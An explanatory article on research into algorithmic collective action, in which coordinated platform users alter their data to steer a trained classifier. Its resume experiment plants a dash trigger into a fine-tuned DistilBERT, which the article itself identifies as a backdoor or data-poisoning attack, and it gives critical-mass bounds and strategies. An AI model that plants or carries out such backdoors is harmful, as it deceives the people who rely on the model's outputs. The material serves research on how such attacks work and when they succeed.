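# Celestine Mendler-Dünner and co-authors on algorithmic collective action in machine learning (ICML 2023)

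## How a group of users can influence a platform's learning algorithm

Algorithmic collective action is a coordinated effort by a platform's users to change what its machine-learning system learns by changing the data they supply. The users need no access to the company's code. They agree on a rule, each applies it to their own data, and the company trains its system on the result. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) built a general theory of such efforts, centred on how large a share of users must take part to get the result they want. They found that the share can be very small if the goal is narrow. In their main experiment, altering fewer than 125 of 25,000 resumes was enough to control how a model labelled any resume containing a planted mark.

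The paper has four authors, Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic. According to a footnote, they are listed alphabetically, so the order does not indicate who contributed what. Mendler-Dünner is a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and her page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also lists affiliations with that institute and the Tübingen AI Center. She later extended the idea to music recommendation with Joachim Baumann and compiled a survey of real campaigns with Dorothee Sigg and Hardt. She also co-organised the *Algorithmic Collective Action* workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 6 December 2025.

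The theory uses three terms from machine learning. *Features* are the information a system uses to make a prediction, and the *label* is what it should predict. On a platform that matches freelancers with clients, for example, the features come from the text of a freelancer's resume, and the label is a skill such as "database administrator". A *classifier* is a function that takes features and returns a label. The firm running the platform fits the classifier to a large set of resumes whose skills it already knows, then uses it to tag new ones.

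Fitting a model means choosing the function that does best on average over all the examples. One freelancer among a million contributes one millionth of that average, so even a blatant falsehood in her data barely changes the function. She can still get the trained classifier to misclassify her, for example by filling her resume with fashionable keywords, but the model stays the same for everyone else. Changing the model requires many people to alter their data in the same direction.

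### The model

Hardt and his co-authors describe the users as a probability distribution, the base distribution P0. It represents the data the population would supply if nobody coordinated, with one data point per person. A fraction α of the population forms the collective. Every member applies the same rule to their own data point, and P* stands for the distribution of the altered points. The firm then trains on the mixture

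P = αP* + (1 − α)P0.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 freelancers join, so α is 0.005, and a tenth of all freelancers ordinarily list database administration among their skills. If all 50 members list it, the formula gives a share in the firm's data of 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.10, or 10.45 percent, which is barely higher than before. A small collective therefore has little to gain from trying to shift averages and has to target a part of the data where few other people appear. If the members also insert an unusual dash after every twentieth word, almost every resume with that pattern comes from the collective, so the classifier learns about the pattern almost entirely from them.

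Members follow a rule called the *strategy*, written h, which turns a data point into an altered one, possibly with some randomness. The collective must choose a strategy that its members can and will carry out. A freelancer may not mind stray dashes in her resume, for example, but she would mind deleting her work history a great deal. She can also change her label if the firm learns skills from what freelancers declare, but probably not if clients or tests supply them.

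*Success*, S(α), measures how far a collective of size α reaches its goal. In the resume example, it is the probability that the trained classifier returns "database administrator" for a freelancer drawn at random from the base distribution, after the dashes are added to the resume. Members alter labels only in the training data, and at this later stage the classifier receives only the resume text. Because the freelancer is drawn from the whole population and not just the collective, S(α) describes how well the dashes would work for anyone who used them. When the goal is to move a whole model towards a chosen target, the authors replace the probability with a distance.

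The *critical mass*, α*, is the smallest α at which some available strategy reaches a chosen level of success, for instance 90 percent. If one strategy reaches that level with 1 percent of users, the critical mass is at most 1 percent, but a better strategy might need fewer. All of the paper's bounds on critical mass are upper bounds like this, so they give a group size that is large enough but do not establish that a smaller group must fail.

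Two simplifications matter when applying this to a real platform. First, the firm does not respond to the collective. It runs its learning algorithm on whatever data arrive, without searching for the collective, discarding odd-looking resumes or switching to a method that is harder to influence. Second, the members are a random sample of the population. P* results from applying h to draws from P0, so before they change anything, the people who join look just like those who do not. Real organisers recruit friends, colleagues and people with the same grievance. Hardt and colleagues leave open whether choosing members deliberately would give a collective more influence.

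The basic model also has only one collective and assumes that it already exists, although each user might prefer to let others do the work. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, observe that most of the literature still studies a single group, while real movements tend to split into several with different sizes and aims.

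### The counterpart to platform power

The 2023 paper starts from gig work. Platforms use machine learning to rank, score and classify the people who work through them, and the paper cites sociological research that links this kind of control to low pay, irregular hours and exhaustion. It also gives examples of workers who already push back through data. Freelancers on Upwork have strategised against its evaluation metrics, sometimes with clients' help, and drivers on ride-hailing platforms have coordinated their behaviour. These efforts lacked a way to calculate how much influence a group of a given size could expect.

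Two of the authors had already worked on the opposite problem. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can change its users' behaviour through its algorithm. Fix a population U of users and a set F of actions open to the firm, such as deploying one ranking rule or another. Let z(u) be user u's current data, and z_f(u) the data the same user would produce if the firm took action f. Performative power is then

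sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Performative power is the largest average change in users' data that any of the firm's available actions would cause, where "dist" is a suitable measure of distance. On a video platform, the users might be creators who adjust the length or description of their videos when the ranking changes, or viewers whose watching hours shift with the recommendations. A firm with little performative power can only learn to predict its users as they are, while one with a lot can also steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or to sell.

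Such power can be large. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports online experiments in which consistently ranking the top search result lower changed its traffic by up to 66 percent.

On its page *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, the authors' research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems connects performative power to collective action, proposing to "turn this question on its head" and ask how participants can exercise power over the platform. The survey follows the same order, with a section on how much a firm can steer a population and then one on how part of a population can steer the firm. The 2023 paper does not cite performative power or present its theory as an answer to it.

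It would be a mistake to read the two quantities as shares of one fixed stock of power, so that more for the firm means less for the users. A short calculation in the *Performative Prediction* survey points the other way. Suppose the revenue from an offering X on a platform is

Y = b(X) + βf(X) + Z,

where b(X) is what the offering would earn with no help from the platform, f(X) is 1 if the classifier selects it for promotion and 0 if not, β is the extra revenue that promotion brings, and Z is random noise with mean zero. If the members' planted mark leaves b(X) unchanged, their average revenue exceeds the average of b(X) by at least S(α)β. So the payoff grows with the firm's influence. On a platform whose promotions do nothing for sales, β is zero, and a collective with perfect control over the classifier earns nothing from it. The comparison is a generous one, though, because its starting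 point is a world without any promotion. A member whose work the platform would have promoted anyway gains less.

### Earlier ideas about users and algorithms

Well before 2023, researchers had studied how people adapt to algorithms, usually from the firm's side. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a firm that publishes a classifier and an individual who then spends money or effort altering their features to get a better result. For example, if a school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody reads. The firm moves first and tries to choose a rule that stays accurate despite such gaming. In the 2023 paper, users move first, as a group, and take advantage of the firm training on whatever data they supply.

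Another line of work began with data strikes, in which users withhold or delete their data to make a company's system worse. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against recommender systems and found that a moderately large one could reduce accuracy to the level of the best systems of 1999. Quartz's *is it time for netflix subscribers to go on strike* put the requirement at 30 percent of Netflix users, or about 55 million people, which is far more than in the resume experiment. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in aims. Strikers want to damage a system's general performance, while a collective that plants a mark wants to change its output on one rare kind of input and doesn't need to affect the rest.

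In *Data Leverage* (2020), Nicholas Vincent, Hanlin Li and colleagues describe strikes as one use of "data leverage", their term for the power that the public has over technology companies because the companies' systems depend on its data. They list three ways to use it: withholding data, supplying harmful data, and giving data to a competitor. Supplying harmful data is known in computer security as data poisoning. It is usually thought of as the work of a single attacker, but they also describe a coordinated form carried out by an organised collective. The 2023 paper analyses something close to this and adds a calculation of how many people it takes. Vincent and Li were later among Mendler-Dünner's fellow organisers at the 2025 workshop.

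### Is this data poisoning?

Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because they see the members as pursuing their own interests by legitimate means, and the conflict as arising from the firm's different objectives. They acknowledge that their results are technically related to work on data poisoning. The most similar technique is the backdoor attack, in which someone adds training examples that pair a hidden trigger with a chosen label, so that the trained model returns the label whenever the trigger appears. The freelancers' plan fits this description exactly, with dashes as the trigger and "database administrator" as the label.

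Later researchers have used the language of attack more readily. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan write of users "forming a cartel" and credit the 2023 paper with a new way to study data poisoning. Their own methods help a collective estimate its chances before its members take any risk, so they do not mean this as a condemnation. They consider collective action distinctive because each data point belongs to a person, which gives it an economic and political side. Aditya Karan and co-authors, in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), also place their work closest to targeted poisoning.

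The claim is wrong about technique, because a filter that removes backdoor triggers would also remove the freelancers' dashes, whatever their motives. It is more plausible as a claim about legitimacy, but legitimacy has to be judged case by case. The 2023 paper's examples range from making a model ignore a sensitive demographic trait to getting a marked resume tagged as highly qualified. In the second case, clients may hire people who lack the skill they need, and competitors who didn't take part may lose work. Vincent and colleagues were more guarded about legitimacy. They judged poisoning inherently deceptive and possibly illegal, for example under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and thought the society and the case would determine whether it counts as dissent or sabotage.

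The resume experiments measured whether the collective got the label it wanted, but not how its strategy affected other freelancers. Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), includes the playlist study with Mendler-Dünner, which did examine the effect on other users. In that study, the collective's strategy barely reduced the quality of the service, and other users' recommendations stayed largely the same.

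## Planting a signal: the strategy, the guarantee and the resume experiment

A collective plants a signal when it teaches the classifier to link a particular change in the features to a particular label, as the freelancers do with their dashes. Write g for the function that makes the change, y* for the target label and f for the trained classifier. For features x drawn at random from the base distribution, success is then

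S(α) = Pr{f(g(x)) = y*}.

The signal set, X*, is the set of all points that g can produce. For the freelancers, it is all resumes with the dashes. Hardt and colleagues also consider a strategy that doesn't use a hidden mark, in which a collective wants to help a vulnerable group obtain a good outcome y*. Members replace their own features with those of a randomly chosen person in the group, so the signal set is the group itself.

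### If members can change their labels

When members control both their features and their label, they can use the feature–label strategy

h(x, y) = (g(x), y*).

Every member adds the mark and declares the target label, whatever their real skill. The number of members needed depends mostly on the share of other people's resumes that already carry the mark. The uniqueness ξ is an upper limit on that share. If one in a thousand of those resumes has the dashes, ξ is 0.001.

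The labels of those other resumes also matter. The suboptimality gap, Δ, is the largest difference at any point in the signal set between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of y*, both under P0. It is 0 if y* is already the most likely label throughout the set, and close to 1 if some marked resumes almost certainly have a different label.

If the firm's classifier has suboptimality ε on the signal set, the collective's success is at least

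S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · (((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)) · ξ.

The proof is short when ε = 0, because the fraction in the middle is then just Δ. A perfect classifier returns whichever label is most common in the training data among people with the given features. At a point x* in the signal set, every member who lands there adds weight to y*. No member declares a rival label, so a rival's weight comes entirely from outsiders, and its lead over y* among them is at most Δ. The classifier therefore returns y* whenever

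αP*(x*) > (1 − α)P0(x*)Δ.

An example shows how often this condition can fail. Suppose 100 of 10,000 freelancers join, with ξ = 0.001 and Δ = 1. About ten outsiders will have marked resumes by coincidence. In the worst case, each of them has the same features as one member's altered resume but a different label, and so cancels that member out. The collective then succeeds on about 90 of its 100 altered resumes. Because members are a random sample of the population, the success rate would also be about 90 percent if everyone added the mark.

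Solving the guarantee for α gives an upper bound on the critical mass for a chosen success level S*:

α* ≤ Kξ/(1 − S* + Kξ), where K = ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε).

To reach 90 percent success with Δ = 1 and ε = 0, a collective needs about 1 percent of users if its mark has ξ = 0.001, and about 9 percent if ξ = 0.01. So the altruistic collective might need 9 percent of all users to help a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. If that group already obtained the good outcome fairly often, so that Δ was 0.2 instead of 1, the collective would need only about 2 percent.

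A collective can therefore succeed with fewer members if it chooses a rarer signal, or one whose existing users often already have the target label. It can't get ξ or Δ from the platform, but Gauthier and colleagues later derived bounds that members can compute from their own pooled data.

### Imperfect classifiers and the 2024 correction

Real classifiers don't always return the most likely label. In the proof, a classifier with suboptimality ε is certain to return y* at a signal point only if y* is more probable there than every other label by more than ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the required margin is about 11 percentage points. For ξ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, this raises the group size that guarantees 90 percent success only slightly, from about 1 percent to 1.2 percent. With ε = 0.4, the group size is about 4.8 percent. At ε = 0.5 there is no guarantee, because the margin would have to exceed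 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

This part of the theory changed after publication. In August 2024 Hardt and his co-authors corrected the role of ε, thanking Etienne Gauthier for finding a mistake. The 2023 conference version had given the bound as

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε).

In the old formula, ε lowers the guaranteed success rate by a fixed amount, however many people join. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee could never exceed about 89 percent. In the corrected formula, ε multiplies ξ, so its effect shrinks as the mark becomes rarer or the group larger. The two formulas give the same result when ε = 0.

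The old proof seems to go wrong in how it counted the required lead. It required y* to lead by ε/(1 − ε) in the joint probability of features and label, but subtracted that amount only once from the total. A single resume accounts for a tiny share of all the data, so a lead of that size is very hard to reach at one point, and the collective would need it again at every other point. The corrected proof compares labels only among people who share the same features.

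The new formula looks more favorable to collectives, but it uses a different ε. The revision measures suboptimality on the signal set, rather than over the whole data distribution as in the 2023 version. A firm's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to ε, because a model can be excellent on ordinary resumes and still have learned almost nothing about the few that carry the mark.

### If members can change only their features

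Members who can't choose their label can still use a feature-only strategy, in which those who already have the target label add the mark and the rest leave their data alone:

h(x, y) = (g(x), y*) if y = y*, and (x, y) otherwise.

This works less well because only some members contribute. The guarantee now depends on p, the least probability that y* has at any x in the base distribution. If even the least likely kind of resume belongs to a database administrator one time in ten, p is 0.1. The bound is

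S(α) > 1 − ((1 − (1 − ε)p − εα)/((1 − ε)pα − εα)) · ξ.

When ε = 0, this simplifies to 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · ξ. If ξ = 0.001, 90 percent success requires 9 percent of users when p = 0.1 and 99 percent when p = 0.01. If members could change their labels, they would need about 1 percent of users in both cases.

An imperfect classifier also weakens the guarantee more here. The bound holds only if p exceeds ε/(1 − ε), so with p = 0.1 it fails at ε = 0.1, a value that barely affected the feature–label strategy.

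On a real platform, p may well be close to zero. It is a minimum over every possible resume, so a single kind that never belongs to a database administrator makes it zero. Hardt and colleagues suggest leaving out the resumes that make p so small. If p is much larger for 99 percent of the population, the collective can apply the bound there and accept a small penalty for the rest.

The strategy can also be improved. Members with other labels do nothing, even if their resumes already carry the mark, which works against the collective. Gauthier and colleagues have these members move their features out of the signal set, which gives a sharper bound.

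### The resume experiment

The 2023 paper tested both strategies on 29,783 resumes from a large platform for freelancers. The task was to predict which of ten IT skills to assign to each resume, and a resume could have several. Hardt and colleagues used 25,000 resumes for training and the other 4,783 for testing. They deleted the first 20 words of each resume because the dataset's creators had extracted the skills from the opening lines, which would have made the task unrealistically easy.

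The researchers took DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and trained it further on the resumes for five epochs, or passes through the data. It then got about 97 percent of individual skill decisions right. Larger models they tried from the RoBERTa family were no more accurate. In total, they carried out more than 2,000 training runs.

The researchers marked resumes by inserting a small dash every 20 words. The dash is one of the 30,522 tokens, or units of text, in the model's vocabulary, but it appears nowhere in the original resumes. The collective was a random fraction of the training resumes, and its target was one of three skills: database administrator (found in 11 percent of resumes), web developer (23 percent) or software developer (50 percent). After training, the researchers added the dash to every test resume and recorded how often the model included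 the target among its predicted skills and how often it ranked the target first.

When its members changed both the text and the label of their resumes, the collective consistently controlled the model's output with well below 0.5 percent of the training data, or fewer than 125 resumes.

Changing the text alone took many more resumes. The model reliably included the target skill once about 10 percent of the resumes with that skill carried the dash. This is about 1 percent of the whole dataset for database administrators (roughly 275 resumes), 2 percent for web developers (roughly 575) and 5 percent for software developers (roughly 1,250). Even then, the collective did not reliably get the target ranked first. That failure matters more for the theory, because the theory concerns classifiers that return a single label, and the top prediction is the closer equivalent.

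In the theorem, α includes members who have a different label and therefore do nothing, so the percentages for the text-only strategy also need care when compared with the formula. A random group that contains 10 percent of all database administrators also contains about 10 percent of everybody else, so α is 10 percent even though only 1 percent of resumes change. The smaller number is more useful to an organiser, who does not need to recruit people who would leave their resumes unchanged.

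Hardt and colleagues suspected that the text-only strategy failed to control the top prediction because p was small. To test this, they gave a fraction of the training resumes random labels, so that every kind of resume had some chance of having the target label. Randomizing even a small fraction of the labels made the strategy far more successful at getting web developer ranked first.

This fits the theory, but there is probably also a more concrete reason. When only web developers add the dash, the rest of the resume already indicates web development, so the model can predict the label with little reliance on the dash. With random labels, some marked resumes have text that doesn't fit their label, and only the dash helps predict it. If this explanation is right, a platform with many labelling errors would be easier to influence in this way.

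For both strategies, a collective of the same size had less success when the model was trained for fewer than five epochs. Results were similar whether the dash appeared every 10 words or every 50. The theory predicts this, because no other resume contains the dash, so changing the spacing cannot make it any rarer.

Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the main result with a different mark in *Sync or Sink*. They again trained DistilBERT, using 20,000 resumes from the same dataset, and inserted a curly bracket every 20 words. When all members followed the instructions and changed both text and label, a group of 100 resumes, or 0.5 percent, got the target ranked first almost every time. The feature-only strategy again needed much larger groups. The original result is therefore unlikely to have depended on the dash, but the study adds no evidence about other kinds of data or models.

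Both studies tested only planting. The 2023 paper has no experiments on its other two goals, erasing a signal and steering a whole model, so the resume data provide no evidence for its theory about those goals.

### How closely the results match the theory

The abstract of the 2023 paper describes a "striking correspondence" between theory and experiment. That is fair for which changes help and which hurt, but much less convincing for how large a group is required. The paper does not discuss this discrepancy.

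No resume outside the collective contains the dash, so ξ is zero in the training data. The last term of the feature–label guarantee is then zero, and the formula predicts complete success for a collective of any size, even one altered resume in 25,000, as long as ε is below 0.5. In the experiments, however, success was low for the smallest collectives and rose steeply as more resumes carried the dash. With fewer training epochs, it took a larger collective to produce that rise.

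The model learned only from the training resumes, where the dash was absent. But ξ could instead refer to the whole population of freelancers, a few of whom might use the dash. A token missing from nearly 30,000 resumes probably occurs in fewer than one in 10,000. At that rate, with Δ = 1 and ε = 0, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.1 percent of users, or 25 of the 25,000 resumes, which is not far from what the experiment found. However, the dash is just as rare after one epoch as after five, so its rarity cannot explain why the threshold changes with training.

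The explanation has to lie in ε, the classifier's suboptimality on the signal set. If a collective falls short of complete success when ξ is zero, ε must be at least 0.5, which means the classifier has not yet properly learned what the mark stands for. More marked resumes or more epochs lower ε, and success follows. The theorem takes ε as given and doesn't cover how quickly it falls, which will depend on the firm's learning algorithm. So the formula explains why a rare mark is a good choice, but it doesn't predict the threshold of under 125 resumes. An organiser would have to find the threshold for another platform by experiment.

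It is also unclear whether the threshold is a percentage. The theory expresses group size as a share of the population, but the signal may work once the mark appears in a certain number of training examples. Hardt and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum showing that a fixed number of altered examples is enough for a backdoor attack on a two-label classifier, provided the model has enough capacity to memorise. Both resume studies used training datasets of similar size, so their results can't show which is right. On a platform with a million resumes, 0.5 percent would be 5,000 people, while a fixed number might be closer to 100.

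## Erasing a signal and steering a whole model

A collective erases a signal when it gets the classifier to ignore a piece of information. Video creators might want a platform to stop taking length into account, for example, or users might want its predictions not to depend on a demographic attribute. Here g is the function that removes the information, for instance by giving every video the same length. Success is the probability that removing it makes no difference to the prediction:

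S(α) = Pr{f(x) = f(g(x))}.

Members leave their features alone and change only their label. Each reports whichever label is most likely when the information is missing:

h(x, y) = (x, argmax_y P0(y | g(x))).

Suppose a platform rates videos "good" or "poor", and 60 percent of cooking videos are good, but only 45 percent of the short ones. A perfect classifier that sees only topic and length would rate short cooking videos poor and longer ones good. Under the strategy, every member with a cooking video reports "good", whatever its length or quality. Among nonmembers' short cooking videos, "poor" leads by 10 percentage points, so once α exceeds (1 − α) × 0.10, at about 9 percent of users, the classifier rates all cooking videos good.

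### How many people erasing takes

The size of the group depends on how much the information mattered in the first place. Hardt and colleagues measure this with τ, the average over the population of the largest change in any label's probability when the information is removed:

τ = E max_y |P0(y | x) − P0(y | g(x))|.

For a short cooking video, the change is 15 percentage points. The collective's success is at least

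S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α) · τ − ε/((1 − ε)α).

To see why, start with ε = 0 and write τ(x) for the change at a particular x. Because members keep their features, they make up the same share α of users at every x, and all members at x report the same label. That label is the most likely one without the information. Putting the information back can lower its probability by at most τ(x) and raise a rival's by at most τ(x), so no rival leads among outsiders by more than 2τ(x). The members' label therefore wins at x whenever

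α > (1 − α) · 2τ(x).

The collective's chosen label is also the most likely one at g(x), because members and outsiders favour the same label there. Averaging over the population gives the term with τ. If the classifier is imperfect, the label needs an extra lead of ε/(1 − ε) over the others, which accounts for the last term.

With ε = 0, a collective that wants 90 percent success needs about 2 percent of users if τ = 0.001, 29 percent if τ = 0.02 and 67 percent if τ = 0.1. Small imperfections in the classifier also raise the requirement. With τ = 0.02, an ε of 0.01 raises it from 29 to about 36 percent. With ε = 0.1, no collective is guaranteed 90 percent success, because the formula gives only 89 percent even if everyone joins. In the planting guarantee, by contrast, ε has less effect when the mark is rarer.

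Even these figures are slightly too low. The 2024 revision calls a classifier ε-suboptimal if it would be perfect after a shift of at most ε in the label probabilities. Suppose ε is 1 percent and one label leads by 50.9 to 49.1 percent. A shift of one point reverses the order, although the lead of 1.8 points is well above the 1.01 points that the formula requires, ε/(1 − ε). Battiloro and colleagues point out that the formula needs a stricter definition of suboptimality, and that the looser one requires a lead of 2ε. This raises the 36 percent to about 43 percent, and the 1.2 percent in the earlier planting example to about 1.5 percent.

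So a small group has a guarantee only when it erases information that hardly affected the label. People planting a signal can change their data to a few rare feature values, where they outnumber everyone else, but people erasing one keep their features as they are, so a 1 percent collective is outnumbered 99 to 1 everywhere. This is discouraging because people would probably most want to erase a demographic attribute when it has a large effect on predictions.

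The guarantee can also overestimate the share of people required, because it depends on how much probabilities change, while success depends only on which label is most likely. Suppose removing the information shifts probabilities by two percentage points everywhere, but the most likely label always leads by more than four. A perfect classifier would already ignore the information, so nobody would need to organise, yet the formula still gives 29 percent.

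Even if a collective succeeds in erasing a signal, it might not achieve much. A classifier that ignores ethnicity can still use a postcode that correlates with it. Gauthier and colleagues note that erasing a feature removes its influence only if that feature is independent of the others.

### Learning the strategy from pooled data

Erasing a signal requires members to control their labels and to know statistics of the base distribution. A lone video creator can't tell which rating is most likely for videos like hers when length is ignored. Hardt and colleagues say that members can pool their data to estimate this, and that larger groups will estimate it better, but they don't work out how much data is needed.

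Gauthier and colleagues object that several of the 2023 paper's strategies are "not available in practice" and that its guarantees depend on quantities the collective doesn't know.

In their framework, the firm trains on data from N users, n of whom belong to the collective. Members know N but see only their own data. Since they are a random sample of the population, their unaltered data show roughly what outsiders will supply. A frequency estimated from n people is unlikely to be wrong by much more than

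√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the chance of error they accept for that estimate. The members allow for errors of this size and compute in advance a success rate that they can expect to reach with, say, 95 percent confidence.

The new bounds are also sharper. The 2023 planting guarantee summarises the whole signal set with two numbers, ξ and Δ. Gauthier and colleagues check at each signal point whether the members who land there are enough to overcome the strongest rival label's lead. If the signal set has only a few points, success rises in steps, one each time the collective becomes large enough to win another point. With many points, the steps blend into smooth curves like those seen in experiments on data poisoning.

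They tested this on simulated data about cars, each with 18 features and a rating of Excellent, Good, Average or Poor. The platform trained on a million cars. The collective campaigned against one kind of SUV, so its members all reported that SUV, varying only the country of manufacture. With five countries, the signal set had five points.

When the members tried to plant the rating "Poor", the computed bound was about 10 percent of users, but just under 5 percent was enough in practice. One can roughly reconstruct the steps from the published label counts. If the five countries are as common among all cars as in the signal set, a perfect classifier would switch to "Poor" for one country at about 2 percent of users and for the other four at just under 4 percent.

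Planting "Excellent" needed no members, since it was already the most common rating for these SUVs. A small collective still could not get a guarantee of success, because it had too little data to be sure that "Excellent" was the most common rating. The bounds are conservative by design, so an organiser who relied on them would tend to recruit more people than necessary.

Members who can't change their rating did much worse, even with the improved feature-only strategy. In that strategy, members with ratings other than the target move out of the signal set, here by reporting a sedan with one safety star. A collective planting "Average" or "Poor" seemed likely to need a majority of users to have much effect, and the bound was uninformative until almost everyone had joined.

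The car experiments assumed ε = 0. Battiloro and colleagues later checked similar planting bounds against trained classifiers, with two collectives altering the data at once, in 30 configurations on synthetic data and 30 on US Census data. With gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, the collectives always did at least as well as the bound predicted. With logistic regression, a simpler method, they fell short in two of the synthetic configurations, where it fit the data poorly. In 17 of the 60 configurations, however, the bound was too weak to predict anything.

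### Unplanting a label

Gauthier and colleagues also introduce a goal between planting and erasing, which they call *unplanting*. The collective wants the classifier to stop giving a certain label to points in the signal set and doesn't mind which label replaces it. Success is the probability Pr{f(g(x)) ≠ y*}. In the car example, the campaigners want the platform to rate the SUV anything but "Excellent".

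It is more efficient for the collective to replace the rating at each signal point with the runner-up there than to plant one other rating at every point. The runner-up is "Good" for four of the five countries and "Poor" for the fifth. The collective finds the runners-up using data from some randomly chosen members, then uses the remaining members' data to estimate how strongly outsiders' data will counteract the change. If the first group is too small, the choice of labels is erratic, and if it is too large, too little data remains for a good estimate. A group of 2,000 worked well.

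The required share under the bound was again about 10 percent of users, but about 3 percent was enough in practice. Planting "Poor" took more users, probably because the runner-up starts much closer to the top. Planting "Good" everywhere worked almost as well, because "Good" is so often the runner-up.

Battiloro and colleagues explain that unplanting is still harder than planting a rare mark because the members have to overcome everyone whose data support the existing association.

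### Where pooling helps least

Hardt and colleagues proposed pooling for erasing a signal, but it is least useful for obtaining a guarantee about that goal. Gauthier and colleagues had to add two conditions. Removing the information twice must have the same effect as removing it once, and each point g(x) must occur often enough in the base distribution, with one label clearly more common there than the others. Setting every video's length to zero would break the second condition, because no real video has zero length. A length that many real videos have would be a better choice.

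The collective needs at least 2 log(1/δ̃)/η² members, where η is a margin by which the leading label must beat its rivals, as a share of the whole population, and δ̃ is the chance of error allowed for each estimate. In the car data, the narrowest lead at any of the five signal points is 8,580 cars out of 3 million. With that lead as η, the formula gives more than six million members, but the platform has only one million users.

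The strategy is much easier to learn than one would expect from that number. A pool of 100,000 cars would contain roughly 7,000 in the signal set, where "Excellent" is about twice as common as the runner-up in every country. Members could easily identify the right label, but they could not prove in advance that the plan would work. This is partly because the bound relies on a statistical inequality that Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge can be loose for rare events.

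A more basic difficulty is that the erasing bound needs enough members at each exact combination of the 18 car features. There are about 2.4 billion combinations, and most will have no members. Gauthier and colleagues expect the bound to be impractical in most cases, and their experiments cover only planting and unplanting. Later work has not filled this gap. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) lists erasing by several groups as future work, and the fuller framework from Battiloro and colleagues covers only planting and unplanting.

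The statistical approach also implies that a collective's absolute size matters, not only its share of users. A collective of 5 percent has four times as much data on a platform of two million users as on one of 500,000, which halves the error in its estimates. Gauthier and colleagues compared platforms of 500,000, one million and two million users, and found that the same share gave a better planting bound on larger platforms. They conclude that larger platforms face higher risks from collective action.

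That conclusion is limited because the comparison concerned the guarantee, not the success rate itself. Planting requires no estimation, so extra data make the members better informed but don't make their strategy stronger. For unplanting and erasing, more data can also improve the choice of labels. But recruiting 5 percent of a platform's two million users means finding 100,000 people.

All of these estimates rely on members being a random sample. Gauthier and colleagues admit that people who campaign against SUVs probably have less data about SUVs than the average user. Their pooled data would then misrepresent the outsiders they have to outweigh. Battiloro and colleagues show that similar bounds hold when members differ from the population, with a penalty proportional to the difference, but members would need outside information to know how large it is.

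### Steering the model's parameters

A more ambitious collective might try to choose the firm's whole model. A list of numbers called parameters, written θ, determines what a model of a given type predicts. The firm looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model does on a data point. The collective wants the firm to end up with a target θ*. Success is the negative of the distance between the firm's θ and θ*, so a perfect score is 0.

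The simpler case is a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, as in linear regression. The gradient of the average loss gives the direction in which it rises fastest and how steeply it rises. At the bottom of the bowl the gradient is zero, so the firm will choose θ* if the average gradient there is zero. Outsiders' data usually have some other gradient at θ*, written gP0(θ*), because they favour a different model. Members therefore supply data from a distribution P′ whose gradient points in exactly the opposite direction. The two cancel if α‖gP′(θ*)‖ = (1 − α)‖gP0(θ*)‖, so

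α* ≤ ‖gP0(θ*)‖ / (‖gP′(θ*)‖ + ‖gP0(θ*)‖).

If the population's gradient has length 0.1 and the members' has length 9.9, then 1 percent of users is enough to cancel the population's gradient. In a collective of 2 percent, each member would alter their data with probability one half, to avoid overshooting. A target that already fits the population's data fairly well is easier to reach, because the population's gradient is smaller there.

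The 9.9 depends on how extreme the members' data can be. In linear regression, a data point's gradient is its features multiplied by the model's prediction error. Hardt and colleagues suggest choosing features that point against the population's gradient and a label below the model's prediction. The further the label is below the prediction, the larger the gradient. If the firm accepted any number, members could raise 9.9 to 9,900, and the critical mass would fall to about 0.001 percent. Limits on the values users can enter would prevent this, as would private training that caps each person's influence. A freelancer would also have to replace her whole data point with an invented one, which is much more demanding than adding dashes to her resume.

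Most people care about what a model does for them, not about its parameters. Hardt and colleagues therefore also consider a collective that wants to raise a utility u(θ) by some amount U. For convex utilities, they show that the collective can be smaller when the utility is steeper around the model the firm would otherwise choose, because a small change to the model is then enough.

Neural networks have losses with many dips, so a firm can't simply find the lowest point. It usually runs gradient descent, which takes repeated steps downhill:

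θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · gP_t(θ_t).

Here η is the step size, not the margin from the erasing bound, and P_t is the data at step t. The collective now supplies new data before every step, chosen so that their gradient is

gP′(θ_t) = −((1 − α)/α) · gP0(θ_t) + k(θ_t − θ*).

The part with gP0 cancels the outsiders' influence, and the rest pulls the model towards the target with a strength k that must be between 0 and 1/(αη). The firm's average gradient becomes αk(θ_t − θ*), so each step multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − ηαk. With α = 0.01, η = 0.1 and k = 100, the distance shrinks by a tenth at each step, and less than 10 percent of it is left after 22 steps.

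This requires far more of a collective than planting a signal does, because members have to see the model after each update and change their data every time. Hardt and colleagues point to federated learning, in which users' devices receive the current model and help to train it. Some of these systems let members send gradients directly, so they don't need to find suitable data. If a platform trains privately on stored resumes, members can't see the current model or send gradients.

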